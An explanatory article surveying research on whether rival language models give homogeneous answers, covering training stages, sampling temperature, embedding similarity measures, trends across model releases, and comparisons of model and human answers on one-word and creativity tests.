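# How similar are the answers and values of competing language models?

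## What it means for competing models to agree

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies and institutes that develop these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, compete for many of the same users. Yet their models often give much the same answer to open-ended questions (those with many good answers), such as how to handle a family quarrel. If someone asks several models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers will mention a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave this resemblance its best-known name, and other researchers dispute how strong it is. To judge how similar the models are, readers need some idea of how developers build them and what "similar" means.

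### How an assistant is made

In the first stage of training, a developer feeds a network enormous quantities of raw text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The result is a base model, which only completes text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that such a model treats an instruction as text to continue, not as a command.

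*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

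Supervised fine-tuning is the first of those later stages. The developer collects questions with good answers and continues the same next-token training on these alone, until the model reliably responds in question-and-answer form. Preference tuning comes next and works on whole answers. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and people, or other models in their place, choose the better ones. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts those choices, and then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

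OpenAI's researchers described this sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. By Lambert's figures, this training took 147,000 hours of processor time for DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for its base model, and the share of computing used for such training has grown since.

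Fine-tuning gives a model particular answers to imitate, while preference tuning only shows it which of two answers is better. Lambert describes the effect of preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Two developers could therefore start from nearly the same web text and end up with quite different assistants, or start from different text and use preference tuning to give their models the same style.

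### Why one model gives many answers

A trained model does not store one answer to each question. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the calculation starts again. Engineers call this random picking sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

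p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay fixed and only the temperature changes:

| Chance of being picked | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Token 2 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
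| Token 3 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Token 4 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 0.5 the model picks the most likely token about 87 times in 100, and at 2 it does so less than half the time. As the temperature falls towards zero it picks that token every time, so the same question should get the same answer, though small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still change it.

Many systems also trim the list of candidate tokens before choosing one. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the toy case keeps the first three tokens, which together hold 98.1% of the probability, and drops the fourth.

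One different token early on can change the whole answer, because each later choice depends on the text so far. If "Time is a" continues with "river" rather than "thief", the rest will probably be about water rather than loss. A model therefore has a range of possible answers, and researchers have to ask the same question many times to describe that range. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Researchers cannot always choose such settings now. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error. A study that includes that model may have to use the developer's settings.

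### Repeating oneself and resembling others

Intra-model repetition is the similarity between one model's answers when asked the same question many times. Inter-model homogeneity is the similarity between different models' answers to that question. If one model always compares time to a river and a rival always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself completely, but a person who consults both still gets two ideas. If both models instead draw evenly on the same ten images, neither repeats itself much, but switching models gives the user no more variety than asking the same model again.

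Real models fall somewhere in between. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study in 13 languages, reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Switching models therefore produced more variety than asking the same model again, but it is hard to say how much more without knowing what two completely different answers would score.

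### Turning similarity into a number

The usual measure of agreement is embedding similarity. An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

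Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the first entry records how far a text is about time, and the second records whether its imagery is of flowing (positive) or of craft (negative). "Time is a river" might sit at (12, 5) and "time is a weaver" at (12, −5). Both vectors have length 13, so their similarity is

(12 × 12 + 5 × (−5)) / (13 × 13) = 119 / 169 ≈ 0.70

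A second river metaphor at (4, 3) scores 63/65, or about 0.97, against the first. The measure correctly rates the two rivers as closer to each other than the river is to the weaver. But the river and the weaver still score 0.70, simply because both answers are about time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, whereas answers to unrelated questions scored about 0.11. A raw similarity score therefore has to be compared with a baseline, which is the similarity one would expect if the effect under study were absent. The choice of baseline can determine whether a score like 0.75 looks alarming or ordinary.

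Embeddings also miss much of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers separately for meaning and for form (how the answers were written). Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, and only 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Raters gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 an overall score of 2 out of 5, because the answers covered different content and differed greatly in length and layout. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606, though 90 pairs is a small sample.

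### Wording, ideas, values and mistakes

Two models can agree in their wording, their ideas, their values or their mistakes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Shared wording is the easiest kind of agreement to spot. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Shared ideas can be harder to spot when the phrasing differs, as when one answer calls time a river and another has the hours running down to the sea. Answers with nearly identical wording can also disagree, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

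*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many such programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions with a seed used 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The spread of 42 sped up sharply around the release of ChatGPT. The text of the programs also grew more alike, but their approaches to the problem did not become significantly more or less similar. Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the method themselves and leaving details such as the seed to the assistant. The result is mildly reassuring about people who use models, but less so about the models, because it leaves open how varied the methods would be if contestants delegated that choice too.

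Values are harder to observe than answers. A value here is a consideration used as a reason in an answer, such as honesty, loyalty or the avoidance of harm. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who pads expense claims. Two models might both advise reporting but appeal to different values, one to honesty and the other to avoiding harm to the user, who could lose their job by staying silent. Or the models might weigh honesty and loyalty identically but give opposite advice because they expect the employer to react differently. One answer reveals little about values, so researchers have to ask many questions and look for a pattern.

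Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence of a shared source than agreement on a right one, since two models may both name Paris as the capital of France simply because it is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For rough comparison, two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some of the excess probably comes from tempting wrong options, which models with no shared history could also choose. A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports substantial agreement on wrong answers, and more of it among the more accurate models.

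### When agreement is a problem

Whether agreement between models is a fault depends on the task. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, note that well-trained models should respond similarly to factual questions but not necessarily to creative ones. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, refine this distinction into eight types of task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so variety would mean error, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. Models should always answer that 196 has nine divisors, though a user might welcome several ways of reaching that answer. A request for a good Mother's Day gift calls for different views. Jain and colleagues warn that a system that pursued variety regardless of the task could misrepresent historical events.

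The effect of agreement between competing models depends on whether informed people converge on the question or still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. Users lose nothing when every assistant reports that smoking causes lung cancer. But if every assistant strikes the same balance between a parent's wishes and an adult child's freedom, a user who might have heard several views from friends hears only one, and switching to another developer's assistant does not help.

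We should expect some agreement between models even on contested questions, because people agree with each other too. Most people, for example, would advise against lending your savings to a stranger. A fair test is whether models agree more than a comparable group of people does, which requires human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues did not collect any human answers.

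Concern about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms, is older than chatbots, and much of the early discussion was about hiring and lending. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's only crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can worsen a group's decisions overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) uses the term more broadly to include decision-makers who rely on similar data or similar models, which is closer to the position of rival assistants. Some of the alarm was probably excessive. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one however many algorithms employers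 use. The objection to monoculture they find perhaps the most compelling is that a single algorithm may explore too little, and so never return to a good option that did badly in its first few trials.

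## Wording, content and change across model generations

Two answers can be similar in their facts, their phrasing or only their topic, and a single similarity score does not distinguish between these kinds of similarity. Qiu and colleagues instead used 25 separate measures. They applied them to current models, then to older and newer ones to see whether competing models are growing more alike, and found that the answer depends on the measure.

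### Twenty-five measures instead of one

The measures cover content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. The vocabulary measures include how varied and how common a text's words are, and the layout measures include its length, headings and lists. The style measures include emotional tone, bold type and stock openings such as "Great question!"

Four of the 25 measures compare content. One is the embedding similarity of the two whole answers. Sentence-level matching uses the same embedding model, but matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other and averages the scores. It then repeats this in the opposite direction and combines the two averages. If one answer makes extra points, the score drops because those sentences have no close match in the other answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that both texts contain.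 ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

To learn which measures track human judgement, Qiu and colleagues recruited eight fluent English speakers, three of whom rated each of the 90 pairs of answers. On the first day, the raters gave each pair one overall similarity score. On the second day, they scored the same pairs separately for meaning and form, using instructions they had not seen before. Meaning influenced the overall scores more than form did, but form had some influence of its own. The rank correlation with the overall score was 0.714 for meaning with form held constant, and 0.326 for form with meaning held constant.

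The best predictor of form was whether the two answers made the same choice about using a list, with a correlation of 0.590. For meaning, sentence-level matching had a higher correlation (0.606, 95% interval 0.462 to 0.722) than embedding similarity (0.417, 95% interval 0.220 to 0.586), but the difference is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the raters agreed with each other only modestly about meaning. Qiu and colleagues edited some answers to vary their headings, bullet points and stock phrases, which probably gave form more weight than it would have in an ordinary sample.

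Still, a whole-answer embedding can miss a factual error, as it did with the pair that scored 0.852 on embedding similarity but low with the raters. Both answers explain what a linear graph is (a set of points joined in a single chain), and both draw one. The first correctly gives the two end points one connection each, but the second gives every point two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own drawing.

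### Similar things in different words

Raw results on 25 measures are hard to compare, since some are in characters and others in cosines. Qiu and colleagues therefore express each measure as a distance (for embeddings, 1 minus the similarity) and put it on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same question, and D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models to the same question. D_random is the average distance between answers picked at random across all models and questions. N is 1 when answers from different models vary no more than repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they are as far apart as randomly picked answers.

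The researchers took their questions from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real user queries that Jiang and colleagues assembled. Eighteen models answered 279 of them at least 30 times each. For embeddings the calculation is

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

and for BLEU it is

N = (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155 ≈ 0.34

| Measure | Random pairs | Different models | Same model | N |
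|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.895 | 0.176 | 0.101 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.559 | 0.321 | 0.263 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 2,296 | 1,511 | 486 | 0.433 |
| BLEU | 0.992 | 0.939 | 0.837 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.507 | 0.404 | 0.080 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.068 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues sum this up by saying that models "say similar things in different words". One of their questions asks for Teacher's Day gift ideas. Suppose one model replies, "Ask every pupil to write a short thank-you note, then bind the notes into a book," and another replies, "Students could each add a message of appreciation to a scrapbook." Both suggest much the same gift, but the sentences share only the words "a" and "to" and no two-word sequence, so BLEU would score them as almost unrelated. Switching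 models would therefore give a user new wording but not a different gift idea.

N depends heavily on the random pairs, so its exact values call for some caution. Answers to unrelated questions have so little in common that any two answers to the same question seem similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.71, or a distance of 0.29, between answers with different ideas. They used another embedding model, so the comparison is rough, but replacing 0.176 with 0.29 would still give an N of about 0.76. Much of the 0.905 therefore comes from the fact that the answers address the same question.

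Stock openings have the opposite problem. A model that begins with "Sure!" tends to do so whatever the question, so random pairs of answers are hardly further apart than different models' answers to the same question, and N is low almost automatically. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a rough ranking for this reason, and use raw distances to study change over time.

### Three years of releases

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend in 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 Infinity-Chat questions once. It also took the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test, in which it proposed original uses for ten common objects.

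Few models came out in 2023 and many have come out since, which makes a fair timeline awkward. The releases fell in 27 different months. Patel and colleagues put these months in order and divided them into nine bins of three, so the early bins span more calendar time than the late ones. Within each bin they paired up models from different providers and calculated each pair's average embedding distance across the questions. They left out pairs from the same provider, whose models may share training data and design. Then they fitted a straight line:

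d = α + βb

Here d is a pair's average distance, b is the number of its bin, from 1 to 9, α is the line's starting level and β is the change in distance from one bin to the next. The estimate of β was −0.01385 for the Alternate Uses Task and −0.00167 for the user questions. Over the eight steps from the first bin to the last, the fitted distance falls by about 0.11 for the task and 0.013 for the questions.

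A provider with many models in one bin would skew the fitted line towards its own habits. To prevent this, the researchers randomly picked one model per provider in each bin, fitted the line to that smaller set and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The slope was negative every time for both sets of prompts, so the trend does not depend on which model represents a provider in a given period. The procedure does not account for new providers, though. If their models resemble existing ones more than the early competitors' models resembled each other, the average distance will fall even if no established provider moves closer to another.

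The size of the fall depends on the task. On the Alternate Uses Task, the narrower test, average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, a drop of at least a fifth. On the user questions it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of that drop came in 2025 or later. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so if newer models write longer lists, two lists could score as more similar simply because both cover all the obvious uses. The researchers leave checks on answer length to later work.

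### How far the two studies conflict

Qiu and colleagues made their own comparison over time using 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took one release a year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). Embedding distance between the models fell by 10.0%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues' findings, but sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and increased on 14 of those 21.

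That count of 14 gives a closing offer of further help the same weight as the answer's content. The difference between models in such stock closings grew by 169%, the difference in the variety of their vocabulary by 78%, and distance on BLEU by 1.2%. Models became more alike in whether they used lists, where the distance fell by 39.8%. The sentence-level result matters most for the dispute because it concerns content and best matched human judgements of meaning. But part of it may come from length, since the gap in length between models' answers widened by 31.5%, and a long answer has more sentences without a counterpart in a short one.

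The two studies' results agree on the one type of measure both used. The studies disagree about whether closer embeddings mean more similar content. Closer embeddings may mean that newer models' answers cover more similar general topics while their specific points differ more.

The samples differ as well. Patel and colleagues included many commercial models and went back to 2023. Qiu and colleagues used five model families, none from OpenAI or Anthropic, which gives only ten pairs of models a year. Their significance tests account for the choice of questions but not the choice of models. The rise in sentence-level distance is therefore good evidence about these 15 models but weaker evidence about the industry. The two teams also used different embedding models, so their distances are not on the same scale.

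A less obvious difference is the number of answers. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per question from each model, and Qiu and colleagues at least 30. With cosine distance, the average distance between two models' answers splits exactly into two parts:

D_inter = average of the two models' D_intra + G

G is the gap between the models' typical answers, measured as half the squared distance between their average vectors after every answer's vector is scaled to length 1. For the 18 current models, the embedding distance between models is 0.176. More than half of this (0.101) is variation among each model's own answers, and the remaining 0.075 is G.

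If every model starts repeating itself more, D_inter falls even when G stays the same. Researchers who collect only one answer per question from each model cannot tell this apart from real convergence. Models seem to be repeating themselves more, since Qiu and colleagues found that distances between answers from the same model fell on 17 of their 25 measures between 2024 and 2026. Some of the decline that Patel and colleagues measured may come from individual models becoming more predictable.

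### Whether each model's range is shrinking

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) separately checks that possibility by comparing the grammar of six base models from 2023 with that of six newer models tuned to follow instructions, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Each model received a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article, and wrote the opening paragraph. A computer grammar of English then identified the constructions in every sentence and the grammatical type of every word, such as a verb that takes an object. The researchers measured variety with two indices from ecology, which are high when many types occur and a few types don't account for most of the uses.

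The newer models used less varied constructions and much less varied word types than the older models, while the newspaper's paragraphs barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The older models had used more varied word types than the journalists, but not more varied constructions. The newer models also wrote longer sentences, with fewer names, dates and measurements. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 1% to 4% of the newer models' output, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' and about a third of the newspaper's.

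All the older models were untuned and all the newer ones were tuned, so tuning rather than age could account for the whole change. The newer models were also prompted to write as professional journalists and produce a paragraph of two or three sentences, which may have made short sentences less likely. Gude and colleagues measured variety within each model, not similarity between models. Six models could each lose variety and still write differently from one another, although short sentences nearly disappeared from all six, which suggests that they share at least one habit.

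Factual content, by contrast, has become more varied in most model families. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They broke the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The effective number of distinct claims per topic (the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety) rose across releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 averaged 2,621, short of the 3,110 in the top 40 web pages from a Google search.

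This finding is compatible with growing repetition, because Qiu and colleagues repeated the same question, whereas Wright and colleagues varied the request. A model might write nearly the same essay on the Berlin Wall every time and still include other facts when a user asks for a speech. But the finding counts against the idea that newer models produce a narrower range of content. It doesn't show whether rival models' answers contain the same claims.

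### Convergence on other tasks

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) also report growing similarity in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, which compares 32 models' answers to 10,000 benchmark prompts. Models released later tended to be closer to those in other families, and the trend held with four different embedding models. However, many of the prompts came from tests of mathematics and general knowledge, where models should converge as they make fewer mistakes. The models also included GPT-2, from 2019, whose answers were far from the other models' and may steepen the trend.

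In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They then measured how much the models' top fifths overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would predict, a method that requires neither right answers nor embeddings. The excess was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. In a typical document the top fifth is 14 sentences, so the older pairs shared about 0.8 more sentences than expected and the newer pairs about 2.5 more. Agreement also rose with model size, and the researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of age. This is probably the best evidence for convergence in substance, though choosing sentences from a supplied text is very different from giving advice.

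In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models gave one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", so agreement could be measured by exact matches. Across six major providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. That figure combines small models and flagships. When Parikh compared models only within each group, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

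GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional even on the stricter comparison. Claude's answers did too for a while, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional of the 105 models. Several later releases, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then moved away from the consensus, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed near it. Such reversals are easier to explain by what a developer does with each release than by a steady pressure on the whole industry.

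## Short-answer tests and comparison with people

One-word answers are simpler to compare than essays, which can agree on some points and differ on others. Two replies to "Name a tree" either match or they don't, so researchers can score them without using an embedding model or deciding how much each difference counts. People can also take the same test in seconds, and psychologists have collected answers of this kind for decades.

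### Counting matches

Collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn independently are the same. If a share p_i of all answers name item i, the chance that both draws name it is p_i × p_i. Adding this up over every item gives

C = Σ_i p_i²

Parikh, whose 105 models answered most of 96 such questions eight times each, provides data for an example. When the models named a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond, 27% sapphire, 21% ruby and 14% emerald. These four contribute

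0.30² + 0.27² + 0.21² + 0.14² ≈ 0.227

and the remaining 8% of answers can add less than 0.01. Two answers picked at random therefore match about 23% of the time.

When told to "Pick a word", the models gave 122 different words, but 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The collision probability is about 0.22, almost the same as for gemstones, even though the gemstone question has four popular answers and the word question has one favourite and many rare ones. Comparing only the share of the top answer would make the word answers look far more alike than the gemstone answers.

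If two models give answers at different rates, the chance that their answers match is the sum of p_i × q_i, where p_i and q_i are the first and second models' shares for item i. Only about one in a hundred random pairs of Parikh's pooled answers comes from the same model, so the figures of 0.23 and 0.22 mostly measure agreement between models.

Small changes in wording can change these numbers a lot. When 44 of the models named "a precious stone" instead of "a gemstone", 88% of the answers were diamond, which puts the collision probability above 0.77. The one-word limit could also have pushed models towards the obvious answer, so Parikh repeated the questions without it and took the first answer in each reply. For trees, oak made up 94% of the one-word replies and 95% of the free ones. Names were an exception. For example, Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, while free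 replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first.

### More agreement than word frequency predicts

Language models might name the same things because they have all read those words often. To test this, Parikh calculated how often each answer would come up if answers were drawn at random from all those the models gave to a question, with each word weighted by its frequency in large collections of text. The most popular answer would have averaged 12% of the draws, but it actually averaged 63% of the models' answers.

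The chance model doesn't explain the vegetable answers. "Potato" is about three times as common in ordinary text as "carrot", yet 92% of the answers were "carrot" and only 4 out of 828 were "potato". "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. Small models don't account for the result either, since the top answer averaged a 64% share among the 87 models from major laboratories.

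Word frequency is a weak baseline for comparison, though. People don't choose a vegetable by how often its name appears in print, and they also find some examples more typical than others. The gap between 12% and 63% rules out word frequency alone as the explanation, but it doesn't show that models agree with each other more than people do.

### What people name first

For that comparison, Parikh used lists that American students wrote around 2004, naming as many members of each category as they could, and took the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sets share.

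| Answer | Share among models | Share among people |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The last row is the only one where the students agreed much more than the models. Most students named the country they lived in, which no model could do, and the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada. The students were a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap between models and people in most categories.

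Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. Models and people had the same top answer in only five of them, so the models were not simply exaggerating a human favourite. The models' votes had as much variety as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people. But 92% of the models' votes went to something that at least one person had also named, so most of their answers were ordinary.

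The comparison between the two groups is imperfect. The students wrote long lists while the models were restricted to one word, so their tasks differed slightly, and the shared categories tend to have an obvious typical member. However, these problems would have to distort the results a great deal to explain the gap between 31% and 95%.

### Three creativity tests

Models might differ more on tasks that reward invention than on naming a tree, which requires none. Earlier experiments had found that people who wrote with GPT-4 produced stories that were more alike. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) asked whether the cause was one particular model or models in general. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, and a January 2025 preprint gives detailed figures.

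In the preprint, Wenger and Kenett gave three standard tests to 22 models and 102 people. The Alternate Uses Task asks for alternative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. Forward Flow gives a starting word, such as "snow", and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 words. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives the example of fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

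In their statistics, Wenger and Kenett used only one model from each of seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, so that similar models from the same family would not inflate the agreement. They combined each respondent's answers to a question into one text, embedded it and measured its cosine distance from every other respondent's text. A larger average distance means the group's answers are more varied.

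| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the distances, and by convention values above 0.8 are large. Individual models were about as original as individual people, scoring slightly higher on the Alternate Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task and slightly lower on Forward Flow. A user could therefore be impressed by one model's list without realizing how similar a rival model's list would be.

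Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model is in six of them. The significance calculations treat the pairs as independent, so they overstate how certain the result is. The size of the gap and its appearance on all three tests are better reasons to believe the result.

Answer format is another possible explanation. The first instructions for the Alternate Uses Task asked models for "short sentences or phrases", and the models' answers were longer than people's. Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions until models and people gave single-word answers about equally often, but this raised the distance between models only from 0.427 to 0.459. When they then discarded every answer longer than one word, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, an effect size of 1.1.

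Wenger and Kenett conclude that the gap comes from the content of the answers. That is probably right for most of it, since Forward Flow answers are all single words and still show a gap of 0.30. But discarding the longer uses cut the gap on the Alternate Uses Task by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142, so longer phrases may have contributed much to the headline figure.

Models from different developers were hardly more varied than models from one developer. On ten objects, the average distance between models was 0.441 for five Llama models and 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. But in Parikh's larger collection, models from the same family were somewhat similar in their rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected if models shared only a general tendency towards common or uncommon answers.

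Some of the people in the comparison could have asked a chatbot for ideas, because Wenger and Kenett recruited them online through Prolific, a website for paid research. The researchers removed 12 of the 114 participants for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks. They also compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person, before chatbots were common. The online group's answers were slightly more varied than the earlier group's on Forward Flow and the Divergent Association Task, and less varied on the Alternate Uses Task.

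Some of the people may have taken their answers from chatbots, which could explain that last result. This would make people look more alike than they are, so the true gap between people and models would be larger than the measured one.

### Asking for something less obvious

Wenger and Kenett asked models for unusual answers through the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Asking for imaginative, "outside-the-box thinking" raised the distance between models on the Alternate Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.503. A stronger version that announced a creativity test and promised $200 for the highest score raised it to 0.576.

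Wenger and Kenett call the improvement slight, though the stronger prompt closed about 42% of the gap with people. Even instructing the models to give bland and soulless answers increased the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come simply from changing the usual prompt.

Parikh's results suggest why such requests help less than one might hope. When 44 models named "an unusual fruit", they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain question, which all 105 models answered. But 44% of the unusual answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so two randomly chosen models would match about 32% of the time. For the plain question, 83% of the answers were apple, so two models would match at least 69% of the time. Asking for an unusual fruit therefore at least halved the chance of a match.

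Models that avoid the top answer without being asked to also tend to make the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison.

Models also give similar everyday advice. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies ordinary questions and recorded 127,918 answers. The models chose Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked which book will change your life. Computer science made up 90% of the answers about what to study. Index funds made up 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer. A separate recount of the data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern.

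Neely reports no human answers to these questions, so it is hard to say how surprising the percentages are. The Artificial Hivemind study has the same limitation. Many financial advisers would also recommend an index fund. The book question is a better test because readers' lives differ so much, and 73% is well above the average of 36% for people's most common answer in Parikh's simple categories. But a survey of readers might also find that many choose the same book.

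Collier was able to change the answers by giving the model either specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. Most of these tests use only the bare question. A user who does the same probably sees more agreement than one who explains at length who is asking and why.

### Web search as a baseline

Human answers are hard to collect for long factual writing, because few volunteers would write 200 essays on a topic like the Falklands War. In their study of 27 models, Wright and colleagues used the top 40 web pages on each topic instead. They collected 70 million claims from about 1.7 million responses.

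One language model extracted the claims, and a second model grouped those that implied each other. Wright and colleagues then calculated the effective number of claims,

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of claim i. With four equally common claims D is 4. If one claim makes up half the total and two others a quarter each, D is about 2.8, because the uneven shares reduce the variety.

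Rare claims complicate the comparison because a source with many of them keeps yielding new claims long after a repetitive source has stopped. The researchers therefore used the number of claims that occurred only once or twice to estimate each sample's coverage, meaning how much of the source's full range it had captured. They trimmed the larger samples until all the models had equal coverage. The web pages had lower coverage than the models even before trimming, so their score probably understates the web's variety.

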